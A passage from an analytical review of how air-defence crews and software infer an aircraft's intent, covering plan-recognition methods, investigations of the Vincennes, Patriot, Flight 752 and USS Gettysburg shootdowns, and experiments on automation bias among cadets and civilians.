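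Ramírez and Geffner, researchers in automated planning, replaced the library with a planner, a program that finds the most efficient sequence of actions leading to a goal. *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020) describes their method. For each possible goal, the planner finds the most efficient plan that includes the observed actions and the most efficient plan that omits at least one of them. If including the actions makes the plan much less efficient, the actor probably has some other goal. An exponential formula then turns the differences in efficiency into probabilities.

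Masters and Sardiña later simplified the method so that it needs only the starting point and the last observed position. Suppose an aircraft takes off 100 km from a ship and 100 km from an airfield in another direction. It flies 40 km straight at the ship, which leaves it 60 km from the ship and 90 km from the airfield. It has saved 40 km on the way to the ship and only 10 km on the way to the airfield, so the evidence favours the ship by a ratio of:

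*exp(β × (40 − 10))*

The rationality parameter, β, represents how strongly the pilot avoids wasted distance. The ratio is about 20 if β is 0.1 per kilometre, but only 1.8 if β is 0.02. The same 40 km of flight can therefore be strong or very weak evidence, depending on how efficient the analyst assumes the pilot to be.

Planners can be slow, which matters when a crew has seconds. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019) describes computing the costs beforehand and looking them up during the encounter. It also states the principle behind the method, that people tend to act optimally "to the best of their knowledge". But the software calculates costs from its own map, not from what the pilot knows. A lost pilot who flies towards a ship without knowing it is there therefore looks the same as one who is aiming for it.

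Brown and colleagues designed a model that could represent such mistakes. It has a list of the adversary's goals, a network linking those goals to likely actions, and another network for the adversary's beliefs about both sides, such as a fanatic's belief that he is invulnerable. The model is closer to how people decide, but it requires analysts to know what the adversary believes. When they described it in 2002, Brown and colleagues had not yet built a prototype.

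### What a capable opponent would do next

Opponents also plan around what the defender will do. In game-theoretic search, the software lists the moves open to each side, follows each one with the possible replies, and scores the resulting positions. It then works backwards, choosing at each step the best move for the side whose turn it is. The number of possible sequences grows quickly. If each side has ten options per turn and takes four turns, there are 100 million sequences, so practical programs look only a few moves ahead or use approximations.

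Kott and Ownby (2015), in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, proposed this approach among others for RAID, an American research program that later tested its software against live opponents in wargames. They warned that finding the enemy's most dangerous course of action, the one theoretically best for the enemy, isn't enough, because doctrine, culture and psychology may lead a real commander to do something quite different.

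Game-theoretic search has a more basic problem with an unknown aircraft, because the user has to supply the opponent's aims. If the scoring rule rewards the pilot for sinking the ship, the software will find the best way to attack, even if the aircraft is an airliner. The search is therefore more useful once the crew knows that the opponent is hostile and wants to predict how it will attack.

A plan can also look as if someone has anticipated the enemy when nobody has. Kott and Ownby describe CADET, a program that filled in the details of US Army battle plans. It used stored rules for enemy reactions, such as assuming that enemy artillery fires when a unit passes through friendly lines within its range. Nine officers graded its plans and human ones without knowing which were which, and gave both about the same marks. Kott and Ownby concede that the plans' apparent ability to counter the enemy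 several moves ahead was "largely an illusion", because CADET never looked ahead.

### Why intent is harder to infer than movement

Pilots with different intentions often fly the same way at first. If the airfield in the plan-recognition example lay directly behind the ship, the pilot would fly the same route towards either. Each kilometre flown would bring both goals one kilometre nearer, so the likelihood ratio would stay at 1 until the pilot reached the ship. Better radar or a faster computer wouldn't help, because the track up to that point would contain no information about which goal the pilot had.

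Some work presented as inferring intent only predicts destinations. *Joint Object Tracking and Intent Recognition* (Liang, Ahmad and Godsill, 2023) estimates where an object is going by modelling it as a follower of an invisible leader. The method was tested on radar recordings of two objects near the port of Antwerp. For one, the estimated probability that it was heading for a protected zone passed 50% up to 20 to 30 seconds before it arrived. The method correctly ruled out the other. A few seconds' warning would help a crew set priorities. The paper presents this as a test of detecting malicious intent, but Liang and colleagues had placed the zone near the radar themselves, so the pilot presumably had no intentions about it.

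The true intention may also be missing from the list. The worked example assumed that the aircraft was either attacking or harmless. Suppose instead that, of every 100 unknown aircraft, one is attacking, five are testing the defences and will turn away, and 94 are harmless. If the testers behave exactly like attackers until they turn, the same three cues now give a 10% chance of attack, half the earlier figure, and a 50% chance of a test. The most likely explanation is now one that the crew hadn't considered. In the model by Brown and colleagues, military planners draw up the list, so the software can't find an objective that the planners failed to imagine. One version of the method by Liang and colleagues includes a "none of these" option, so it doesn't have to force every object into a listed category. Its designers still have to specify how an object with an unlisted destination would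 move, and the option doesn't identify what the pilot is doing instead.

Intentions also change in response to the defender's actions. A warning may persuade an attacker to give up, while a pilot who believes the ship is about to fire may attack without having planned to. Liang and colleagues allow the destination to change at random moments, but not in response to what the defender does, and they leave evasion to future work. The software by Bhutia and colleagues discards its accumulated evidence about intent when new evidence conflicts with it too sharply. This lets it respond quickly to a real change, but a pilot who knew about it might erase a suspicious record with one brief, harmless-looking turn.

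An opponent who knows the cues can also weaken them by imitating harmless aircraft. In the table, 80% of attackers and 20% of harmless aircraft close and descend, which gives a ratio of 4. If half of the attackers start to fly like harmless aircraft, the share of attackers showing the cue falls to 50% and the ratio to 2.5. If all of them do, the ratio is 1 and the cue no longer helps to identify attackers. The result is worse if the crew keeps using the old table. An attacker who answers the radio, stays on the air route and doesn't close and descend would appear to have a 0.07% chance of attacking, far below the 1% for an aircraft the crew knows nothing about.

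Software can help with the imitation. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) models an observer who infers an actor's goal from its actions. The paper is about legibility, or how easily an observer can infer the goal, but an opponent could use the same kind of model to find a route that makes its goal hard to infer.

Some cues are harder to fake than others. An attacker can easily answer a radio call, but it has to come within range of the target at some point, and flying at an airliner's height until then may spoil the attack. Crews should therefore give more weight to cues that an attacker can't fake without giving something up.

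Kott and Ownby also suggest asking which possible explanation would help the enemy most if the defender believed it. This is a good precaution in planning, when analysts have time to look for further evidence. It is dangerous for a crew with seconds to decide, because the explanation that helps an attacker most is always that the aircraft is harmless. A careful attacker would try to resemble an airliner that is on its route and answering the radio. If a crew treats that resemblance as suspicious, innocent pilots have no way to show that they are not a threat.

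### Waiting for better evidence

Longer observation usually improves the inference. Bhutia and colleagues designed their software for short observations. They accept that a judgement from one second of data is less accurate, and update it with each further second of data. But observing for longer leaves less time to decide.

In the worked example, waiting for more evidence can be better than firing at once. Suppose the crew considers a missed attack six times as bad as a wrong shot. It should then fire if the probability of an attack is above about 14%, so at 19.5% it should fire if it has to decide now. But suppose that in a few more seconds it could see whether the aircraft keeps coming after a final warning, as 90% of attackers and 30% of harmless aircraft would. If a wrong shot counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.80 from firing at once and 0.36 from waiting and firing only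 if the aircraft keeps coming, provided that the crew can still act in time.

Waiting also gives an attacker the chance to strike before the crew fires. With these numbers, waiting remains the better choice as long as an attacker has less than about a 42% chance of striking first. That chance is close to zero early in the window but rises steeply near the end, so the best decision can switch from waiting to firing within a few seconds, even though the aircraft has done nothing new.

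The clearest evidence of intent also tends to come late, because the last stages of an attack differ most from an innocent flight. The pilot who attacked USS Stark made his intent unmistakable only when he launched the first Exocet.

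## What investigations of mistaken shootdowns found

On 3 July 1988, a little over a year after the attack on Stark, the crew of another American warship in the Persian Gulf, the cruiser USS Vincennes, fired before an aircraft's intent was clear. They shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system recorded its data on tape, so investigators could compare what the sensors measured with what the crew said and did. Official investigations have since examined two aircraft lost to Patriot missiles in Iraq in 2003, a Ukrainian airliner shot down near Tehran in 2020, and an American fighter shot down over the Red Sea in 2024.

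### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

After the attack on Stark, the US military revised its rules for the Gulf. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the new rules stressed that commanders did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. A regional directive also required crews to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

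Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with military aircraft. Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter there on 25 June, and American intelligence had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. The airliner left 27 minutes late, while the crew of Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats.

| Local time | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded height | What happened on Vincennes |
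|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 ft | The radar detects the aircraft, and a sailor labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 ft | A sailor reports a possible F-14, and another puts that label on the large display |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 ft | The ship tells the regional commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 10:22 | 20 | About 10,000 ft | Captain Rogers holds fire |
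| 10:23 | 16 to 12 | 11,000 to 12,000 ft | Crew members report that the aircraft is descending, and Rogers decides to fire |
| 10:24:05 | Under 12 | Over 12,000 ft | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 10:24:43 | 8 | 13,500 ft | Two missiles hit the airliner |

During those seven minutes, a round also jammed in one of the ship's two main guns. The crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots to aim the other gun, which threw books and loose equipment off the consoles. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, estimated that Rogers learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he decided to fire, but effectively had less than a minute to decide.

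The F-14 label came from a separate IFF console. The airliner answered throughout in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use. But a sailor at that console briefly saw a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that Iranian F-14s used. The console accepted replies only from a range that the operator set by hand. He had set it near the airfield, and it did not follow the airliner as it moved. Investigators thought unusual atmospheric conditions might have carried in a reply from a military aircraft on the ground at the airfield. The main Aegis system, which matched each reply to a track, recorded only Mode III for the airliner.

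The mistake about height is harder to explain. The tactical information coordinator, a sailor, announced over the internal voice circuit that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, and repeated this whenever the circuit was free. His own console would have shown it climbing. The senior air-defence officer, who sat next to Rogers, passed the report on without checking the read-out in front of him. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he had found reliable. Rogers did not normally use his own read-out, and the large screens he was watching could not show height.

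A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure what is happening rejects data that don't fit. Crist found this the most reasonable explanation. The explanation is plausible, but nobody can test it on a single event, and the two specialists arrived after the hearings had closed.

Some of the Vincennes crew may also have made a more mundane mistake, reading another aircraft's data. The tapes show that Vincennes first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number the nearby frigate USS Sides was using. Three minutes later, the British destroyer HMS Manchester transmitted 4474 as the number of a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. One Vincennes crew member selected 4474 for five seconds, and the aircraft with that number was flying at 448 knots. Two sailors later remembered the airliner flying at about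 445 and 450 knots, although the tapes show about 380. The tapes don't prove that the crew confused the two aircraft, and neither Crist nor Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, raised the possibility in his comments on the report.

Crowe noted that the three people who supported the coordinator's report might not have reached that view independently. If they had only heard the report on the circuit, their agreement added almost no evidence, just as two cues with a common cause are weaker evidence than two independent ones.

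The aircraft's silence was also weak evidence. The crew broadcast five warnings on the military distress frequency, although ships in the region had been briefed that airliners wouldn't answer on it. It broadcast four more on the international frequency, which airliners were supposed to monitor, but investigators found that the wording of such warnings did not clearly identify the aircraft being warned. The usual traffic suggested an airliner. Ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, while F-14s had flown one patrol a day from there over the previous eight days. The gun battle made an attack more likely than on a normal morning, but nobody could have said by how much.

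Several people could have stopped the shot. One officer on Vincennes jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The regional commander had approved the engagement on condition that the ship gave a warning first, but he had no time to verify the ship's information. On Sides, about 18 miles away, two sailors recognised the track as a scheduled airliner. Both said they told their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of Sides judged that the aircraft was no threat to his ship and turned his attention to another aircraft.

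Crist and Crowe both thought that Rogers had acted reasonably on what he knew, but they disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Crist thought it "may have been pivotal", which implies that checking the altitude might have saved the airliner, and he criticised the senior air-defence officer for not checking. Crowe doubted that a check would have settled the matter, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. On his view, Rogers would probably have fired anyway. Rogers testified that altitude was one piece of information among many, which fits either view.

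Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran, which he said had started the gun battle and then let an airliner fly into it. The same report records that Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the battle. Another copy of the report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), includes a covering memorandum that ordered the withdrawal of an administrative censure Crist had reported. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Pentagon announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to their displays. The Navy later funded a long series of experiments on how crews judge intent.

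### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as a civilian one climbing after take-off. The Navy's evidence supports their claim that Aegis showed the aircraft climbing, but not that it identified the aircraft as civilian.

Aegis recorded a height, a course, a speed and a Mode III code. These did not show that the aircraft was an airliner, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used Mode III and followed commercial routes. The crew had entered the only identities in the system, first "unknown assumed enemy" and then F-14. Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised" as able to identify an aircraft's type.

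The Vincennes crew neglected accurate height data and accepted a misleading IFF reply, both of which came from the ship's equipment. This looks more like a crew that had settled on an explanation and noticed whatever fitted it than like a general distrust of automation. The crew did not overrule software that had identified the aircraft as an airliner, so the case is not a clear example of people rejecting a machine's better judgement.

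### Patriot in Iraq

On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The system had classified their aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, which blamed the way Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing, the battery's autonomous operation and the lack of an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal from the Tornado.

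The crew also had little information they could use to question the classification. The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. The British Ministry of Defence concluded that, as a result, the crew did not have the widest possible picture of the airspace.

Later in the war, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed Lieutenant Nathan White. Accounts differ on whether an operator approved the shot. Breaking Defense repeats Hawley's account, in which the system was still in automatic mode and fired once the crew readied the launchers. Brookings cites a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, in which the operator approved Patriot's recommendation "without independent scrutiny". Accounts of the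 Tornado differ in a similar way. Breaking Defense describes a system that fired unless somebody overrode it, while Brookings describes troops who acted on its recommendation.

This matters for the remedy, because a rule requiring a person's consent could have helped only if nobody had already given it.

Like Bainbridge, Hawley thinks people are very poor at watching a machine for mistakes. He calls relying on them to do so a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and automation that is reliable enough to leave alone. The Army's choices made this problem worse. Kahn and colleagues describe 2002 guidance that made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and training that critics said favoured rote drills over judgement. The Army later improved the training, but not enough to satisfy Hawley.

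His explanation of the two events is informed, but it can't show how often monitors accept bad advice. Laboratory experiments are better suited to measuring that.

### How few missiles there were

The Pentagon sent Patriot to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks. According to a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, the first 30 days saw nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter and 41,000 friendly aircraft sorties. With so few attacks and so many friendly flights, false alarms could make up a large share of the alarms crews saw, even if friendly aircraft rarely triggered them.

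Suppose that Patriot detects every attack, and that each attack produces one alarm. The share of alarms that are real is then:

*real attacks ÷ (real attacks + sorties × false-alarm rate)*

The table compares the nine attacks with an invented war in which there were 900.

| False alarms | Expected number in 41,000 sorties | Alarms that are real, with 9 attacks | Alarms that are real, with 900 attacks |
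|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 sorties | 41 | 18% | 96% |
| 1 per 10,000 sorties | About 4 | 69% | Over 99% |
| 1 per 20,500 sorties | 2 | 82% | Over 99% |

With nine attacks and one false alarm per 1,000 sorties, a crew that fired on every alarm would be right less than one time in five. Firing would make sense only if missing a missile were more than about 4.6 times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. In the invented war, the same software would be right 96% of the time, and a crew that trusted it would look sensible.

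The last row roughly matches what happened. Two wrong shots in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500, and two of the 11 engagements that Hawley counts hit friendly aircraft, so 82% did not. But the rate of false alarms could have been much higher than the rate of wrong shots if crews dismissed most of the alarms. It could also have been higher per aircraft exposed, because many of the 41,000 sorties probably never came within range of a Patriot radar.

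On the third day of the war, crews could have known that the sky was full of friendly aircraft and that few missiles had arrived, even though they couldn't have known the final totals. The Defense Science Board criticized Patriot's way of operating, procedures, displays and software as unsuited to those conditions.

The Army later required crews to engage aircraft and cruise missiles in manual mode. Its manual still allows automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and says crews typically use it. The rule therefore has the same gap as the proposed five-second minimum and would not have covered the F/A-18 or the Tornado.

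### Ukraine International Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq housing American troops, an Iranian air-defence unit fired two missiles at a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just taken off from Tehran. All 176 people on board died. Iran's Civil Aviation Organization reported that the unit had not properly realigned its mobile launcher after moving it, so its bearings were off by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport could look like something arriving from a different direction. The operator tried to report the target to the command centre, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the approval his orders required.

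The operator was required to get consent before firing, but the person who needed to give it never heard the request. The rule could still have worked if the operator had held his fire when the link failed. But he believed he was watching a cruise missile, and waiting might have seemed more dangerous to him than breaking the rule.

The misalignment would also have been hard to notice from the display alone, because every track would have moved smoothly and at a believable speed, but in the wrong direction. Comparing a known airliner's displayed position with its position on an independent radar would have revealed the error at once.

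Iranian officials were investigating their own country's armed forces, so their account calls for some caution. A Canadian government team that reviewed the evidence in 2021 found no sign that anyone had planned the attack, but it held senior Iranian officials responsible for leaving the airspace open to airliners while their forces were on alert.

### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two crew members of one jet ejected just before a missile destroyed it. The other missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind a second jet, and the cruiser had also targeted a third.

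Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives the timeline from the Navy's 152-page investigation, published in December 2025. Times below are in Zulu, the military's name for universal time, which is three hours behind local time.

- About 5 p.m.: Aircraft take off for planned strikes.
- About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m.: Link 16, the data network that shares tracks between ships and aircraft, is down.
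- During the evening: The Houthis respond faster than expected, and the strike group reassigns some strike jets to defend against drones and missiles. Captain Justin Hodges, who commands Gettysburg, is surprised and calls his superiors to voice concern.
- Before the launch: Some radio messages go unacknowledged as aircraft return. Observers on Gettysburg believe that every friendly aircraft has landed, and two jets still in the air carry the label "unknown".
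- 11:25 to 11:26 p.m.: Gettysburg fires both missiles.

The strike group's lawyer noticed friendly-aircraft symbols on something others had identified as an anti-ship cruise missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain could have ordered a ceasefire but did not for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

The aircrew had been watching Gettysburg and at first thought the missile was meant for a drone. They realised their mistake when the missile turned towards them. After that they could save themselves only by ejecting or outflying it.

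Link 16 had been working again for more than two hours when Gettysburg fired, so that evening's outage doesn't explain the error by itself. Investigators put more weight on a false belief that Link 16 and IFF were working properly. Both had been failing for weeks, and the strike group had largely left the IFF faults unaddressed. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* also cites limits in the cruiser's own radar and problems with the radar on the E-2D early-warning aircraft.

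An invented example shows why that belief was dangerous. Suppose a hostile object never answers IFF, and one unidentified track in 21 is hostile. If only 1% of friendly aircraft fail to answer, silence raises the chance that a track is hostile from about 5% to 83%. If faults make 20% of friendly aircraft silent, the chance rises to only 20%. A crew that doesn't know about the faults will put the chance at 83% when it should be 20%. Believing that all friendly aircraft have landed is worse, because then even weak evidence can seem to show that a track is hostile.

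The investigators concluded that Hodges had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. In its summary, the U.S. Navy blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning people on the cruiser did not challenge a mistaken decision strongly enough. The two ships spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart. One strike group official complained that their joint exercise was too short to find out what didn't work and try something else.

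The Navy relieved Hodges of command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in the region, also took some of the blame for misjudging the combined risk from poor equipment and limited training.

### What the crews had in common

Telling crews to trust their systems more, or less, would not have prevented all of these losses.

| Case | Effect of trusting the displayed data more | Who had, or could have had, better information |
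|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Would have corrected the height, but not the IFF error | Sailors on USS Sides |
| Patriot and the Tornado | None, because the crew already trusted the system | Units with a working data link |
| Flight 752 | None, because the bearings were wrong | The command centre and civilian controllers |
| Gettysburg | Little, because the label was already wrong | The jets' crews and the carrier's staff |

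Better information usually existed outside the unit that fired. This supports the earlier point that a reviewer is most useful when they have information the system lacks. A second officer looking at Patriot's display would have seen the same false missile, but someone with the flight plans might have recognised the Tornado.

However, a connection to those people isn't enough. Sides could have radioed Vincennes at any time, and people in the Truman strike group heard the pilots' warning before anyone ordered a ceasefire. Somebody has to recognise that the information matters, send it to the person about to fire, and have the authority or confidence to interrupt. The Vincennes crew had about four minutes to do this between the F-14 report and the turning of the firing key.

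Rank seems to have made it harder to interrupt in the two naval cases. The officer who suggested that the aircraft was commercial spoke up once, while the coordinator repeatedly called out the false report that it was descending. Loudness and repetition probably made the weaker evidence seem stronger. A formal challenge procedure might have helped by requiring a named person to check the raw data whenever anyone questioned an aircraft's identity. Crowe made a similar recommendation, that an officer should confirm important reports, particularly those that arrive just as the captain is about to fire.

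Another question is how much danger a crew should accept while it checks a target. Larry Lewis, who wrote the Center for Naval Analyses report, suggests that uncrewed systems could wait or move closer to identify a target, since losing a machine is better than killing the wrong people. This advantage doesn't extend to a warship with several hundred sailors on board.

### How far investigations can be trusted

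First accounts of mistaken shootdowns are often wrong. Crowe initially told reporters that Flight 655 had been diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its normal air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, the investigation contradicted him on all three points. The same caution applies to the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the shootdowns to Kuwaiti air defences and said the cause was under investigation. Two days later the Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had fired the missiles, a claim that The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relayed but could not confirm. Neither account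 is enough to support conclusions about air-defence software.

Even honest witnesses can be wrong. Several members of the Vincennes crew remembered the airliner being between 6,000 and 8,000 feet when Rogers fired, but the tapes showed it above 12,000. Without the tapes, investigators might have concluded that the aircraft was descending. The tapes also had gaps, because engineers could not recover what Rogers and his two senior advisers had done at their consoles. The report can show what those consoles should have displayed, but not what the three men looked at.

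Anyone who reads the Vincennes timeline also already knows that the aircraft is an airliner, so its rising altitude stands out. If Rogers saw the altitude rising, he did so while dealing with gunboats, a jammed gun and a hard turn. Crowe was right to insist on this context, though he was also defending the Navy and had given the mistaken first account himself. Knowing the outcome makes it easy to exaggerate how obvious the right answer was, but sympathy for the crew can lead readers to excuse a failure to check a number on a screen.

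The more serious problem is that investigators study failures. They found that officers on Vincennes relied on spoken reports instead of reading the data. Officers may do this in nearly every fast engagement, including those that end well. If so, the habit can't explain why this one ended badly. Testing this would require records of similar encounters in which crews made the right decision. The Vincennes report suggests there may have been many. American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges to aircraft in the month before the shootdown, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft, and USS Halsey warned away a potentially threatening F-14 the day before the shootdown. No comparable investigation reconstructed how those crews reached their decisions.

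Without such a count, it is hard to tell whether a reform reduces mistakes or replaces one kind with another. The rules that encouraged Rogers to fire early were a response to the attack on Stark, whose crew never fired. After the 2003 shootdowns, the restrictions on Patriot protected friendly aircraft but, in Hawley's view, left it unable to stop the missiles it was meant to intercept.

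## Laboratory experiments on people who use decision aids

Experimenters, unlike accident investigators, can give wrong advice to hundreds of people and correct advice to hundreds more, then count how many change their answers. Two recent experiments did this with a simplified version of an air-defence crew's job, in which participants had a few seconds to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy.

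### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. Participants could tell the aircraft apart by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. Everyone began with five practice rounds with clear pictures, immediate feedback and no time limit. In each of the ten real rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and could see only part of the aircraft.

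After most answers, the participant received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could keep the first answer or switch. In about one round in nine, the participant received no advice and the first answer stood. Participants had a time limit for identifying the aircraft, but Horowitz and Kahn do not mention one for deciding whether to switch.

The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right. They described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained on the task or as still undergoing testing and training. The advice was right about half the time under both descriptions.

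People found the task very hard. They averaged 2.65 right answers out of five in the practice rounds, when guessing would average 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a source described as well tested, so switching answers isn't in itself a sign of bias. People also seemed to take their own ability into account. Those who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

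The most discussed result is that people with a moderate knowledge of AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index, and estimated the chance of switching at 20% at the bottom of the index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. They see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their view, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, those who know a little overrate it, and those who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

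The curve is consistent with that account, but it includes every switch, even the good ones. A more informative analysis covers only switches that followed the algorithm's advice, made by people who had done badly during practice. As their AI background increased, the share of these switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70%, which suggests better judgement. However, the sample included few experts, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

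### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

To measure automation bias, the researchers used only advice from the "AI" in the five easier rounds, where a careful person could check it against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer after wrong advice in 3.9% of these trials, and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages understate the problem because they include trials with correct advice, which could not mislead anyone. Among trials with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. The 95% confidence intervals were 4.4% to 12.1% and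 15.0% to 21.3%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, even though the cadets made only 20 of these errors.

It is less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that their military and AI training helped, but they didn't vary the training. The cadets had also all been selected for one American institution, West Point, and took the test three years after the civilians, by which time AI tools were more common. They got 77% right in practice, against 52% for the civilians. The adjustment allows for practice scores and AI background, and neither predicted who would follow wrong advice. Something else seems to have made the cadets less likely to follow it, which could be training, selection, or taking the exercise more seriously.

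The experiment also found little difference between the effects of AI advice and human advice. Civilians switched in 12.1% of trials after AI advice and 11.1% after human advice, and cadets in 6.5% and 6.1%. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as its text does, without explaining why, but cadets switched less than civilians in both.) So most of what the experiment measures as automation bias is probably a willingness to take advice from anyone. The officer on Vincennes who ignored his own read-out was likewise relying on a colleague.

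### Did people really reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of cadet trials and 45.1% of civilian trials, and conclude that people reject correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice. The trial counts don't support this conclusion. According to the paper, the analysis covers only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals are about twice as large as that would allow. They roughly match the number of all easy rounds with AI advice. For the cadets, 236 people × 5 easy rounds × 4/9 (the share of rounds with AI advice) gives 524, and the reported total is 516.

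If the advice was right in half of those trials, the counts work out as follows.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials with wrong advice (half) | 258 | 796 |
| Switched to the wrong answer | 20 (8%) | 143 (18%) |
| Trials with correct advice (half) | 258 | 796 |
| Counted as "algorithm aversion" | 229 (89%) | 718 (90%) |

The third row nearly matches the adjusted estimates of 8.3% and 18.2%, which is a good sign that this reading of the totals is right. On this reading, the last row can't be a count of people who rejected advice they needed. The paper counts 229 trials as aversion, but if cadets were right at first as often as in practice, only about 59 of their 258 trials with correct advice gave them anything to correct. In the other 199 or so, the AI agreed with a first answer that was already right, so they had no reason to switch.

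Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from people's confidence in their first answers. The measure also counts people who agreed with the AI, which makes the problem bigger.

The true rate of aversion is hard to work out. An estimate that again uses the practice scores is that cadets who started with a wrong answer kept it about half the time despite correct advice, and civilians about four times in five. That would mean cadets were better than civilians at both accepting good advice and resisting bad advice, whereas the paper finds no difference in aversion. But the cadet figure is based on about 59 trials, and it would change a lot if the split between right and wrong advice were slightly uneven.

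### How good a reviewer would they make?

The same counts give rough values for the catch rate and the rate of wrongful vetoes in the earlier formula for the benefit of review. These values rest on the same assumption as before, that first answers were as accurate as in practice. A final answer that disagrees with the advice counts as a veto. Cadets would then catch about 69% of the wrong recommendations and veto about 12% of the correct ones. Civilians would catch 34% and veto 38%.

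If 5% of an aid's recommendations to fire are wrong, review by such a cadet is worthwhile when a wrong shot is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a missed threat. For the civilians, the threshold is about 21 times, slightly worse than the 19 for a reviewer who vetoes at random. The civilian figure is sensitive to their initial accuracy. It would be about 10 if practice had taught them enough to get 65% of the easy rounds right at first.

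Even so, the comparison shows that oversight depends heavily on whether the reviewer can do the task unaided. A person who can't tell the aircraft apart adds little by approving the software's answer, even if they are very sceptical of AI. Aircraft-recognition training might therefore improve oversight as much as a course on the limits of AI, and an experiment could compare the two.

### Recommendations and evidence

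In both aircraft experiments, the aid always gave an answer and never pointed out a feature of the aircraft that the participant might have missed. Other experimenters have compared aids that recommend an action with aids that only organise the evidence.

Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, studied how to divide work between people and software for the Tactical Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. The Navy expected to launch up to 128 missiles in one strike. When a new target appears, someone has to choose which missile to divert. Cummings and Guerlain would have software find the missiles with enough fuel and a suitable warhead, because this is a long search by fixed rules. But picking the best of them may depend on information the software lacks, such as an intelligence warning that another target will soon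 appear nearby.

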